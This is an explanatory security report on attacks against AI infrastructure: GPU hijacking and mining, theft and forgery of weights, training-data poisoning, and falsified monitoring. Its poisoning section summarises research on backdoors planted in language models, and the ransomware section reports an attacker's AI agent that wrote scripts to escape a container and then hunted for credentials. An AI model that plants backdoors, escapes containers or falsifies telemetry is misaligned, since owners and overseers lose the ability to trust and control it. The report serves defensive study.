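Morin calls LLMjacking "the new cryptomining". Her employer named the practice and sells protection against it, but the sums involved do support her comparison. However, the largest bills come from stolen keys, not hijacked servers. A key to a commercial model lets the thief draw on all the provider's GPUs until a quota or spending alert stops him. A hijacked server with eight GPUs can answer only a limited number of questions a day, and only with models that fit on them.

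Mining income is better compared with the rent that the stolen GPUs could fetch. At the market rate of $1.29 an hour each, eight A100s rent for $248 a day, and mining Ravencoin on them earns about 1.2% of that. A thief who could rent out the stolen server, or sell the output of a model running on it, would earn more than by mining, even at a 98% discount. Companies that own their hardware have noticed the same gap. Bloomberg's *AI Pivot Pushes Bitcoin Miners Toward a 70% Revenue Milestone* (2026) reports that the big Bitcoin mining firms are on track to earn most of their revenue from AI by the end of the year.

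The thief may also want to use the owner's model. In June 2026, Clark's team at Sysdig watched someone use an open Ollama server to run an automated hacking tool for about eight and a half hours. The tool needed hundreds of model calls per attack, which would have cost money on a commercial service. A self-hosted model has no per-call charge, so the owner would not have received an unusual invoice. Researchers have counted roughly 175,000 exposed Ollama servers, though many probably run on modest hardware.

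Yet intruders with other options still mine cryptocurrency. In 2026, PoeLLM put thousands of servers to mining, many of which were running AI services. In June, analysts at the security company Darktrace saw a server that gave its owner access to Amazon's language models start to mine Monero, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The intruder might have been able to reach much more expensive resources through that server, but may not have noticed, since mining malware usually installs itself without anyone checking what the server is for.

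Mining's main advantage is that a thief can do it even on servers with no GPU and no valuable keys, and has no customers to complain when a machine disappears. It is therefore probably the easiest use of a stolen AI server, though rarely the most lucrative. A competent thief can combine it with other uses, for example by stealing a server's keys and leaving a miner behind. Microsoft (2026) observed intruders on LiteLLM servers collecting secrets and a database as well as installing a miner.

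A new coin could make mining more attractive for a while. Pearl, launched in April 2026, replaces hashing with matrix multiplication, the same arithmetic AI models use, so AI hardware is good at mining it. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-compute cryptocurrency Pearl sparks a GPU mining rush* (2026) reports that one RTX 5090, a consumer card, briefly earned $33.80 a day. So many people rented cloud GPUs to mine Pearl that revenue per card soon fell by about half, to $17.19. The article also describes a study that found prices for budget GPUs rose by about 38% on one rental marketplace. A 2026 listing by MiningBoard puts an H100's earnings from this kind of mining at $10.83 a day after electricity, or about $87 for eight.

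That is eight times what the same cards would earn on Ravencoin, and enough to give attackers a reason to look for H100s to hijack. But Pearl trades only on minor exchanges and its block reward will keep falling, so income from mining it may well decline as it did for earlier GPU coins.

### Delayed work, investigation and rebuilding

The owner also loses work that doesn't appear on the computing bill. The updated version of the malware that Censys found on ComfyUI servers switches each NVIDIA GPU to a mode in which only one program can use it. Once the miner is using a GPU, the owner's jobs can't start on it. The ShadowRay attackers sometimes killed running jobs, and a training run killed this way loses all progress since its last checkpoint.

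Cleaning up takes time as well. Stopping the miner on an infected ComfyUI server achieves little, because three separate mechanisms bring it back. A fake performance monitor downloads the malware again every six hours, and the attacker also plants it in the workflow that ComfyUI loads by default. Rebuilding the server from a clean copy is safer than trying to remove each piece, provided that the owner doesn't restore the infected workflow. The malware also uses any SSH keys it finds to copy itself to other machines, so the owner has to check those machines and replace the keys.

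Downtime alone can cost the owner far more than the thief earned. Bath's supercomputer was out of service for nine days in 2020. Losing an eight-A100 server for that long would cost $5,200 to $6,900 at the cloud prices above, not counting staff salaries. The thief would have to mine on that server for about five to six years to earn as much.

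## What data and models can an intruder steal, forge or destroy?

An intruder who can mine cryptocurrency on a training node can usually also reach the job's data, model and passwords. The owner can recover from stolen GPU-hours by paying the bill, but can't retrieve a stolen copy of the model and may never discover that the model was altered.

### What a compromised node exposes

| What an intruder can copy | Where it is | Why it is there |
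| --- | --- | --- |
| Credentials | The job's environment variables and settings files | The job logs in to storage, databases and code repositories |
| Training data | Shared storage that the node mounts | Every node reads part of the dataset |
| Weights and checkpoints | Shared storage, local disks and GPU memory | Training resumes from them after a crash, and inference servers load them |
| Users' requests and answers | The inference server's memory and logs | An ordinary model can only process readable text |

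Operators let a training job's account read the whole dataset and the recent checkpoints, so an intruder who runs code under that account can read them too. Every node needs access to the whole dataset because the software normally shuffles it and gives each node a different portion in every pass. When a node fails, its replacement also has to load the latest checkpoint before it can join in. In the ShadowRay 2.0 campaign, a single compromised server could access the 240 GB archive.

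Operators can restrict write access much more tightly than read access. A job has to save new checkpoints and logs, but it rarely needs to change its training data or overwrite an old checkpoint.

Model weights take up little storage relative to the money spent producing them. A model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each fills 140 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 19 minutes. A full checkpoint is several times larger because it also holds the training software's running averages, but a thief can use the model without those. Credentials are smaller still, but the owner can cancel them after a theft, which isn't possible with weights.

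### Data left behind in a GPU

An intruder without root access may still be able to read another user's data if they share a GPU that doesn't clear its memory between programs. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes how its researchers used this flaw to read another user's conversation with a language model.

The leak was in local memory, a small, fast area inside each of the GPU's compute units where programs copy the numbers they are working on. Affected GPUs didn't clear it when a program ended, so the next program could read the leftovers by reading the area before writing to it. AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units with 64 kilobytes of local memory each, so one read of them all yielded about 5.5 megabytes. The victim's model had about 33 layers, and reading after each layer yielded about 181 megabytes per query.

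That is far too little to copy the model, so the researchers worked round the gap:

1. The attacker's program collects about 80 megabytes of weight fragments, enough to recognise which public model the victim is using. The attacker downloads the same model.
2. The program then watches for the model's last layer. That layer's weights are too large to catch, but the attacker already has them. Its input is only about four kilobytes and fits entirely in local memory.
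3. The attacker multiplies the stolen input by the downloaded weights and gets the victim's answer, one word fragment at a time.

The recovered text had some missing, repeated and wrong words but was easy to follow. The researchers had simplified the attack by replacing one of the victim program's calculation routines with a more conventional one. The last step also works only if the model is public, because the attacker has to download the model's last layer.

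Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven makers and found the leak on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Google found it on some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA and Arm confirmed that their devices were not affected, and Trail of Bits did not see the leak on Intel's. Most AI clusters use NVIDIA GPUs, so this flaw did not affect them. Cloud providers rarely let strangers share a GPU in the way the attack requires, although Trail of Bits observed the leak between containers on shared Linux servers.

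By January 2024 Apple's A17 and M3 chips contained a fix, but a laptop with the older M2 still leaked data. Qualcomm had patched some devices, and Imagination had released a fix in December 2023. One set of drivers for AMD's GPUs already wiped local memory, but it used a separate GPU program to do so, and an attacker's program could run before the wipe.

AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode that stops programs from running in parallel on the GPU and clears registers, another kind of fast storage, between programs. According to AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, a bulletin on a related flaw, an administrator has to turn the mode on, and it slows down GPUs that several programs share. AMD began releasing the mode in May 2024. AMD (2026) has since listed a new flaw in how its GPU firmware cleans up shared registers.

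### Forging the training data

An intruder who can write to a dataset can add, alter or delete examples. Scrambling a large part of the dataset will make the model do badly in tests, and the owner will investigate. A backdoor is much harder to notice, because the model misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

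The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They used about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per weight, a common rule of thumb, and half or double that for some of the smaller models. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random and trained every combination three times. Each poisoned document had ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger.

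The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

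The number of poisoned examples was also the most important factor in fine-tuning, the shorter training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

Souly and colleagues were mainly thinking of someone who plants documents on the public web. An intruder on the storage servers has an easier job, because he doesn't need a crawler to collect his documents, and he avoids the filter if the owner has already filtered the data. His documents take up a few megabytes at most. If the 13-billion-weight model's dataset contained 260 million documents of about 1,000 tokens each, an employee who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing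 a poisoned one.

The study does not show that such an intruder could control a finished product. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages, and they say earlier findings on this are inconclusive. In a separate experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and further training on clean data gradually weakened this behaviour. The backdoors they tested also produced simple behaviours, either gibberish or a change of language. A backdoor that made a model write subtly insecure code might need many more examples.

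If a backdoor survives, it could stay hidden as long as the model is in use. The fine-tuned models behaved normally without the trigger, even when given similar phrases, so ordinary tests would not have found the backdoor. Any later model that the owner trains on the same dataset could have it too.

### Sabotaging the training code

An intruder who can edit the training code can sabotage training without touching the data. He can change how much the model learns from each example, discard some of the updates or make jobs crash. The model then learns badly or the run keeps stopping. Both also happen for innocent reasons, so the team may spend weeks looking for an ordinary bug.

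The best-known accusation of this kind concerns an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. The company confirmed on 19 October 2024 that he had maliciously interfered with a model training task in his own team, which develops advertising technology. It had dismissed him in August and informed his university. According to the South China Morning Post, ByteDance said the incident had not affected its official commercial projects, online operations or large language models.

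TechNode (2024) quotes an online rumour that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost millions of dollars, which ByteDance called exaggerated. Yicai Global's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* reports that the same rumours included a loss of tens of millions and a story about malware connected with Hugging Face. ByteDance did not give its own figure in October, but the headline of a Fortune article by Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, presents $10 million in damage as fact.

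In November ByteDance sued the former intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. According to TechNode, the company alleges that he tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. He has repeatedly denied any involvement, so the method, the motive and his responsibility are all in dispute. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) describes the target as infrastructure for training large language models, which seems to conflict with ByteDance's statement that those models were unaffected.

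The lawsuit is probably the best public guide to the size of the loss, because a company suing for damages has little reason to ask for less than it lost. In October, by contrast, ByteDance had a reason to play down the damage. Its claim of $1.1 million therefore makes a loss in the tens of millions unlikely. If the allegations are true, the tampering went on for up to two months inside a large technology company.

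### Swapping checkpoints and deployed weights

An intruder who can overwrite the latest checkpoint can change what the model has learned so far, either by editing the weights or by restoring an older copy, which would undo all the training since. Some checkpoints are saved in Python's pickle format, which can contain code that runs when the file is loaded, so a forged one could take over every node that opens it. The newer SafeTensors format avoids this by storing only numbers and a description of them.

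Restarting training from an old or badly damaged checkpoint should cause a sudden jump in the model's error rate. A small, careful edit might not cause a jump, but later training may gradually undo it, as clean training did with the language-switching backdoor. An intruder who wants the change to last would therefore do best to edit the final checkpoint, which gets no further training.

An intruder could also copy the weights on an inference server, fine-tune the copy on their own machine to add a backdoor, and put it back under the same name. The file would have the same size and format, and the model could still pass the owner's usual tests. The backdoor would remain until the owner installed a new version or reloaded the old one from a clean copy. Crude damage, such as GPUHammer's worst bit flips, is much easier to notice because users would soon complain.

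### Altering answers on their way to the user

An intruder who controls the inference server, or a gateway in front of it, can alter requests and answers without changing the model. They could add an instruction to each request, or replace a web address or a line of code in the answer. Checks on the weights would not detect this, because the weights are unchanged.

An intruder can also forge answers for only one customer, so that the owner's test questions still get unaltered answers. The customer is then the person most likely to notice, but may well mistake a forged answer for one of the many errors language models make by themselves. The forgery can continue for as long as the intruder controls the server.

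An owner who suspects tampering can rerun a logged request on a clean copy of the model and compare the new answer with the logged one. This works best if the software always picks the most likely next word. Most services add some randomness, so even an unaltered model can give different answers to the same request. The log must also be accurate, and an intruder with root access to the server can edit any log stored there.

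### Ransomware that looks for models

Intruders can also destroy data. In July 2026, researchers at Sysdig found ENCFORGE, a ransomware program evidently designed to target AI systems. In *JADEPUFFER evolves*, Clark (2026) attributes it to an operator that Sysdig calls JADEPUFFER, which appears to use an AI agent to carry out its attacks.

The agent got in through Langflow, an open-source tool for building applications around language models. Langflow versions before 1.3.0 let anyone who could reach the server run Python code on it without logging in. CISA had listed this flaw as exploited since May 2025. Langflow was running in a container, and the agent's first attempt to download ENCFORGE into it failed. But the container had access to the control channel of Docker, the software that runs containers. Any program that can use that channel can start a new container with full access to the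 host, which amounts to root. The agent wrote and corrected six scripts in under five and a half minutes to get a working escape from the container.

The ENCFORGE ransomware encrypts about 180 types of file, including PyTorch checkpoints, SafeTensors and GGUF model files, Parquet training data and FAISS indexes, which help applications search large collections of text. A developer of general-purpose ransomware would have little reason to think of LoRA files, which hold small fine-tuned changes to a model, but ENCFORGE's built-in help suggests adding them.

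The program encrypts only parts of each file, which is much faster for files of this size and still makes them unusable. It locks the encryption key with a public key, so only the holder of the matching private key can unlock it. In JADEPUFFER's previous attack, on a database, nobody had stored the encryption key, so paying the ransom could not have recovered the data.

Clark found no networking code in ENCFORGE, so the program can't copy files out. The operator could therefore only offer to unlock the files, whereas many ransomware groups also threaten to publish stolen data. But the agent searched the container for cloud keys and passwords before it tried to run ENCFORGE, so the owner would still have to replace every credential that Langflow could read.

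All this comes from one observed session. The Hacker News notes that Sysdig named no victim and did not publish how many files ENCFORGE encrypted. The server may have been a decoy rather than a real company's machine. Clark mentions that the agent had understood text "planted" for it during the earlier attack, and the server was still vulnerable when the agent came back. The session is good evidence that someone has built ransomware for AI files, but not that anyone has lost a model to it.

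Clark estimates that rebuilding a production model would cost $75,000 to $500,000 but gives no detailed breakdown. He also claims that owners can't restore encrypted models, which is true only if they have no other copy. A weights file is as easy to restore from a backup as any other file, and Clark recommends keeping backups.

### What a signature can catch

The simplest defence against forgery is to record a hash of each file and check it before using the file. If anyone changes a single bit, the hash no longer matches. But an intruder who can rewrite a file may also be able to rewrite the list of hashes, so the owner should sign the list. To do this, the owner uses a private key to compute a number from the list, called a digital signature, which nobody can produce without that key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key.

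Suppose a curator prepares a dataset of $n$ files, $d_1$ to $d_n$. Her software computes the hash $H(d_i)$ of each file and collects the hashes in a list $m$. At noon on Tuesday she signs $m$ with a private key that she keeps on a separate machine.

Suppose an intruder adds 250 poisoned documents to file $d_{48}$. When the training job starts, it recomputes the files' hashes, finds that the one for $d_{48}$ differs from the signed list of hashes, and stops. If the intruder has also changed the list to match the altered file, the job still stops because the list no longer matches its signature.

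Suppose instead that he breaks in on Monday, while the curator's cleaning software is still writing the files. The poisoned documents are already in $d_{48}$ when her software computes its hash. She signs the list on Tuesday without knowing what the files contain, and every later check succeeds because it only confirms that these are the files she approved.

Signing earlier narrows this gap. NSA, CISA and partner agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK (2025) recommend that owners sign a dataset as soon as they receive it and that whoever revises it signs each revision. They also recommend keeping an append-only record of every change, and aborting training and auditing the data if the check fails. If the curator had signed the raw data on Sunday, a colleague could repeat the cleaning on another machine and compare the results. The comparison would reveal $d_{48}$, provided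 the cleaning software gives the same output each time.

Hashes also help against an attack that requires no break-in. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and the domains can change owners. The agencies warn that an attacker could buy enough expired domains to poison such a dataset for about $1,000, or in some cases $60. If the list includes a hash of each page's original contents, anyone who downloads a page can check whether it has changed. The hash doesn't help if the page was poisoned before the curator listed it, because it will match the poisoned contents.

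An intruder can also defeat signatures by stealing the private key and signing whatever he likes, much as the attacker in October used LiteLLM engineers' own accounts to approve a poisoned release. Someone with root access to the training node can skip the signature check or change the data in memory afterwards. A node that signs its own checkpoints will also sign forged ones, so it's safer to sign them on a separate machine. Even then, the signature shows only that the checkpoint hasn't changed since that machine received it.

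NSA, CISA and partner agencies also suggest adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Experiments by Souly and colleagues, published five months later, give good reason to doubt that this works when clean and poisoned data are mixed. Training on clean data after the poisoned data helped, but only gradually. Watching for abrupt changes in a model's performance, which the agencies also advise, can miss a backdoor because performance doesn't change until someone uses the trigger.

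### Repeating part of the training

Hashes can't show whether a node did its calculations correctly. To check that, an owner can rerun training from one saved checkpoint to the next on separate machines, using the same code and data, and compare the result with the later checkpoint. If someone changed the code on the original nodes, the two should differ.

The comparison is rarely exact because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. These small differences grow as training continues. The owner can force the calculations into a fixed order, which usually makes them slower, or accept small differences and risk missing a small forgery.

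Repeating the whole run would double its cost, so the owner would probably check stretches at random. If a run has $n$ stretches, the intruder tampered with $k$ of them and the owner repeats $r$, the chance of picking at least one bad stretch is

$$1 - \binom{n-k}{r} \bigg/ \binom{n}{r}.$$

If an owner divides a training run into 100 stretches and repeats five at random, which adds about 5% to the computation, the owner has a 68% chance of catching an intruder who tampered with 20 stretches, but only a 5% chance of catching one who tampered with a single stretch. Random checks are therefore much better at catching lasting sabotage, like that alleged at ByteDance, than a single intervention. They don't detect poisoned data, because the repeat uses the same data.

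### Copies that an intruder can't reach

Offline copies are the main protection against ransomware. A copy helps only if the intruder can't encrypt it too, so it has to be on a disconnected system or on storage where files can't be changed or deleted for a set period. A second folder on the same file system would not have helped against ENCFORGE, which searches the whole host.

Large clusters often hold too much user data to back up, but the final weights are usually only a small fraction of it. The 70-billion-weight model above would fit on an ordinary portable drive. The owner should also back up the training data if possible, or at least keep a signed record of where the data came from and how to rebuild it, since retraining requires that data.

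Backups help against forgery only if the owner keeps old ones. If someone alters a dataset in March and the owner finds out in September, every backup made since the change contains the forgery. The owner can identify a clean copy by checking it against hashes signed before the change. Each backup also gives a thief another copy to steal, so the owner has to encrypt it and store the key elsewhere.

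## How do intruders falsify the readings that would reveal them?

An owner who never notices an intruder has no reason to check signatures or restore backups. Because each node reports its own telemetry and logs, an intruder with root access can change what the owner sees. In October 2026 an attacker falsified GPU readings by altering one library on the node.

### The path of a GPU reading

Sensors on the GPU card measure its temperature and power draw. NVIDIA defines utilisation as the share of a short sampling period, one second at most, during which at least one program was running on the GPU. The GPU's driver, which runs inside the operating system's kernel, collects these values. NVML, a code library on the same node, reads them from the driver and passes them to monitoring tools such as nvidia-smi, which prints a table of the node's GPUs and the processes using them.

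Operators can't run nvidia-smi by hand on thousands of nodes all day, so they automate the job. NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) gathers readings from every GPU in a node, largely through NVML. A companion program, DCGM Exporter, publishes them as a plain text page on the network. According to NVIDIA's *DCGM-Exporter*, each line gives one reading, such as clock speed or memory temperature, with the GPU's number and unique ID. Prometheus, a widely used monitoring program, fetches the page from every node at regular intervals and stores the values, and a dashboard charts them.

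| Stage | Where it runs | How an intruder could falsify a reading there |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensors and firmware | The GPU | Alter the firmware, which NVIDIA signs to prevent this |
| Driver | The node's kernel | Load a kernel module that changes the driver's replies |
| NVML | The node, as an ordinary library | Put an altered library in its place |
| DCGM and its exporter | The node, often in a container | Replace the exporter, or publish an invented page on its port |
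| Prometheus and the dashboard | A management server | Break into that server and edit the stored values |

The monitoring stages after NVML only copy and store what they receive, so a false value from NVML reaches the dashboard unchanged. NVML is also convenient to tamper with because an attacker can replace it without changing the driver.

### The SANSAR intrusion

SANSAR is a set of mining tools that Elastic Security Labs found on three GPU hosts. According to The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026), the attacker got in through an exposed Ray job agent, the part of Ray that starts jobs on a node. Some of the attacker's jobs ran nvidia-smi and sent the list of GPUs to an outside server. Another opened a reverse shell, which the attacker used to add an SSH key to the account Ray was using.

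The attacker then gained root access. Elastic could not establish how, or whether there were other victims. How the attacker did this matters to defenders because an ordinary account normally can't replace a system library or load a kernel module.

As root, the attacker installed an altered version of NVML that passes each request from a monitoring tool to the real library and changes the answer before returning it. If a GPU is mining at 97% utilisation, 68 degrees Celsius and 310 watts, the tool receives a utilisation of 0%, a random temperature between 36 and 46 degrees, and a random power draw between 100 and 200 watts. The altered library also removes the miner from the list of processes using the GPU.

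Running the exporter in a container probably wouldn't help. NVIDIA's container software normally gives containers the host's copy of NVML, so the exporter would load the altered library too.

The false readings are not very realistic. An idle A100 or H100 usually draws less than 100 watts, so 0% utilisation at 150 watts would look odd on those cards. A real card's temperature also changes gradually. If SANSAR picks each value independently and evenly from its range, successive temperature readings would differ by more than three degrees on average, and successive power readings by about 33 watts. An engineer who plotted the readings might well become suspicious, but an alarm triggered only by a hot or busy card would not go off. The trick works best on GPUs that the owner believes are idle, because a researcher who had just started a training job would wonder why the dashboard showed no activity.

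The altered library hides only what tools read through NVML. The miners would still appear as processes on the node, so the attacker also installed a kernel rootkit named to look like part of the system's temperature control. The rootkit hides chosen processes and directories and removes connections from the node's list of open network connections, but the traffic still crosses the network.

The rootkit survives a restart because the attacker added it to the boot image, which holds the temporary file system Linux uses before switching to the normal one. The rootkit can therefore load before any security software that starts from the normal file system. Updating the kernel may not remove it, because the attacker built it with a standard Linux tool that can rebuild kernel modules for new kernel versions.

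SANSAR's main program starts and stops separate miners for the CPU and the GPU, opens command lines for the attacker, and can flood another server with connection requests. It also maintains the altered NVML. It receives orders through Tor, a network that conceals who is talking to whom, and exits if it detects a researcher running it in a debugger. A separate backdoor looks up the address of its control server in a smart contract, a program stored on Ethereum's public ledger. The contract serves the same purpose as PoeLLM's poem, but no company can delete it from the ledger the way GitHub can delete the poem.

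### How a rootkit edits the process list

A program that lists processes has to get the list from the kernel, usually through a shared library. A user-level rootkit makes the program load a library that removes the attacker's entries from the list. The malware that Censys found on ComfyUI servers includes a rootkit of this kind. Such a rootkit can't hide processes from a tool that contains its own copies of the library functions, because the tool never loads the attacker's library.

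A kernel-level rootkit edits the list inside the kernel, so even that tool gets the false version. Some malware uses both methods. Trend Micro's researchers describe an example in The Hacker News' *Quasar Linux RAT Steals Developer Credentials for Software Supply Chain Compromise* (2026). The malware has a user-level rootkit and a kernel component that hides processes, files and network ports on its operator's command. It targets the machines of software developers, whose passwords could let an attacker insert malicious code into the packages they publish.

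Writing a kernel rootkit used to take rare skill, since a mistake can crash the whole machine, but this may be changing. Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink* analyses a rootkit from a larger set of malware for Linux servers in the cloud. Another security company, Check Point, found evidence that one developer had produced the whole set with an AI programming tool in under a week. Elastic's copy of the source code had gone through at least four generations, so a reliable version may have taken longer.

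### Hiding while the readings stay true

Some intruders leave the monitoring software alone and make the true readings look harmless. A miner capped below full load, like the one that Akamai's decoy attracted, can stay under an alarm's threshold. The attacker doesn't need root to set the cap, but gives up part of the income. The miner in Elastic Security Labs' fake-installer case, which ran on ordinary PCs, avoids this loss by stopping only when somebody opens an analysis tool, so that person doesn't see the load. A central monitor that stores readings around the clock would still record it.

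Ray's dashboard showed no GPU use on the ShadowRay 2.0 cluster even though its GPU memory was occupied, and the reason is less clear. Wiz lists hiding GPU use from Ray among the attackers' methods. Lumelsky and Elbaz attribute the zero reading to the miner running in a subprocess, a separate program that the Ray job had started. This could explain why Ray didn't count the miner as part of a job, but not why a reading for the whole card would be zero, since a subprocess keeps the card just as busy. Lumelsky and Elbaz don't report an altered NVML like SANSAR's.

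### Erasing the logs

Telemetry shows what a machine is doing now, while logs record who logged in and what they did. An intruder who gets in unnoticed may still have left log entries while gaining root access.

Group-IB, a security company, reported in July 2026 on attackers who mined Monero on a victim's Linux servers after getting in through a trusted outside company. They gained root but did much of their work from ordinary accounts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cryptominer Abuses Linux PAM to Hide From SOC Analysts* explains that they abused a Linux login rule that lets root act as any other user without a password. Security teams watch root closely but rarely monitor ordinary users. The attackers scheduled the same restart task under several accounts, so a defender who cleaned up only the root account would see the miner return.

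They also stopped the main logging services and altered the login records, which left little trace on the disk of how they had become root or switched accounts. The miner deleted its own file after starting. Linux lets a program keep running after its file is deleted, so a disk scan would find nothing and an investigator would have to examine the machine's memory. The miner could also appear in the process list under the name of a legitimate program such as SSH.

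Group-IB does not describe the servers as AI machines, and the miner was a modified XMRig that adapted itself to the CPU. But the method does not depend on the type of server or miner, and log cleaning seems fairly routine. Wiz (2026) describes another mining campaign, reportedly active since at least 2023, in which attackers guess SSH passwords, then install log-cleaning tools and interfere with common Linux commands.

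Group-IB advises operators to send logs immediately to an outside system that intruders can't alter. This preserves entries from before the attacker gained root, including the first login. It gives less protection afterwards, because an attacker with root can write false entries that the node will forward like any others.

### Crashing the monitor

An attacker who can't falsify the readings may still be able to stop them. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* describes CVE-2026-47483, a flaw in DCGM Exporter that researchers at Lava reported to NVIDIA. Besides the page of readings, the exporter offered pages that help developers measure its own performance. Some of these keep a request open for as long as the sender asks, and every open request uses memory. If an attacker sends enough requests at once, the exporter runs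 out of memory and crashes. The extra load can also slow any training or inference on the same host.

An attacker needs only a network connection to the exporter, not a password or an account on the node. Lava's team first assumed that operators had switched these pages on by mistake, but then saw the same behaviour in NVIDIA's unmodified official container. Aqua Security's *300,000+ Prometheus Servers and Exporters Exposed to DoS Attacks* had already warned about the same kind of page in the wider Prometheus software. NVIDIA published its bulletin on 28 July 2026 and now leaves the pages off by default. Lava advises installing version 4.8.2 or later.

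NVIDIA scored the flaw 8.2 out of 10. The scoring details in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) show a high impact on availability and none on integrity, so an attacker can stop the readings but not change them. The record lists no known exploitation, though that assessment dates from the day the flaw became public.

A crash in the monitoring software is much easier to notice than SANSAR's false zeros, because it leaves a gap in the charts. But an alarm that checks only whether utilisation is too high won't go off when there is no reading, and monitoring software also crashes for innocent reasons. The operator needs a separate alarm for missing data, and somebody who treats missing data as a possible attack.

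### What open monitoring pages tell a thief

Lava's researchers found more than 2,000 servers whose DCGM Exporter anyone on the internet could read without a password. In four scans between March and May 2026, these servers listed more than 12,000 different GPUs, which Lava valued at about $100 million. The servers belonged to nearly 300 organisations, and 44% of the GPUs were in the US. About a quarter of the servers also exposed the pages that can crash the exporter.

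Operators have had little reason to consider these readings sensitive. Trend Micro's *Observability Exposed* notes that Prometheus's security guidelines don't treat them as secret. When outside testers raised the issue in 2018, the Prometheus team regarded open readings as expected behaviour.

The readings are useful to a thief, who can learn the exact model and number of GPUs in a server before breaking in. SANSAR's attacker had to run a job on the victim's machine to get that information. By fetching the page of readings every few minutes for a week, a thief could also see when the GPUs are idle and mine only then, so that nobody's job slows down. The collected data would also show the server's normal readings, which would help the thief invent better false ones than SANSAR's.

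Another program, Node Exporter, publishes details about the rest of the server. Lava found 12,096 servers where Node Exporter described the fast network adapters that clusters use, though many of these servers did not expose GPU readings. One page identified a Dell server model, its version of Ubuntu, its firmware and an active network port running at 400 gigabits per second. A thief can look up known flaws in those exact versions. Where a server exposed both exporters, the researchers could match its GPU activity to its software and network.

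An open page doesn't show that anyone broke in, and Lava doesn't report that thieves have chosen targets this way. Some owners may not have known about the exposure. The cloud provider Voltage Park, which had the largest group of exposed hosts, said its customers had set up all 71 of the open DCGM Exporters on its network. Lava recommends putting the exporters on a private network and letting only the monitoring servers connect to them.

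### What a compromised node's readings can prove

An intruder with root access can falsify the readings a machine reports, so normal readings aren't evidence that the machine is clean. Encrypting or signing the readings on their way to the dashboard doesn't solve this, because the machine would encrypt or sign the false values.

If two tools on the same node disagree, one of them is faulty or somebody has tampered with it, and the operator should investigate. Agreement doesn't confirm a reading, because both tools may have received the same false answer. Better evidence has to come from somewhere the intruder doesn't control, such as a power meter outside the server or logs copied off the node before the break-in. A processor can also sign a statement of which software it started, although an attacker with physical access may be able to forge one.

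Governments would face a harder version of this problem if they used GPU readings to check what AI developers are doing. A developer hiding a training run would not have to break in to falsify the readings, because the owner of a machine already has root access. Tajdari writes in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) that many proposals for governing AI computing depend on monitoring GPUs and are unworkable if developers can defeat that monitoring. Her study tries to recognise AI training from NVML readings alone.

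## How can unauthorised computing be detected?

Heavy use is normal on an AI cluster, so an alarm for high load would go off for every training job. The alarm could also miss a miner that uses only half of the processor, like the peer-to-peer miner that Akamai's decoy attracted.

Alarms based on processor use miss many miners even on ordinary servers. In *CryptoGuard*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) rebuilt an earlier detector that flags any process using more than 10% of the processor. It caught between 64% and 81% of miners, depending on the type of miner and how long the detector watched. On a training cluster, the same rule would also flag nearly all legitimate work.

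GPU load is more useful for detecting unauthorised computing when the owner compares it with the job schedule. A load of 95% is normal during a training run but suspicious on a node with no scheduled job. Other signals, such as network traffic and power draw, can help distinguish a miner from a legitimate job.

### Connections to mining pools

A miner's messages to its pool cross the network even if a rootkit hides the connection on the node. Many organisations block known pool addresses and search unencrypted traffic for mining messages, but pools change addresses and most now offer encryption.

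In *CryptoCatch*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) detect cryptocurrency mining from the timing and size of packets, which encryption doesn't fully hide. More than half of the mining packets they recorded were 105 to 110 bytes long, compared with less than 10% of packets in normal traffic. Their software examines packets in groups of ten and picks out connections that look like mining. It then contacts the suspected mining pool and asks for work, as a miner would. Even an error message can confirm that the address belongs to a pool, if it has the format that mining software uses. Of the 149 pool addresses they tried, 147 responded in this way.

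One detection program was trained on seven cryptocurrencies, including Ravencoin and Conflux, which thieves mine on GPUs. It was tested on six hours of campus traffic, in which 150 of 28,074 encrypted connections were mining. At its more sensitive setting, the program found 132 of them, or 88%. It also flagged 3.85% of the ordinary connections, about 1,075 false alarms, but contacting the suspected mining pools eliminated all the false alarms.

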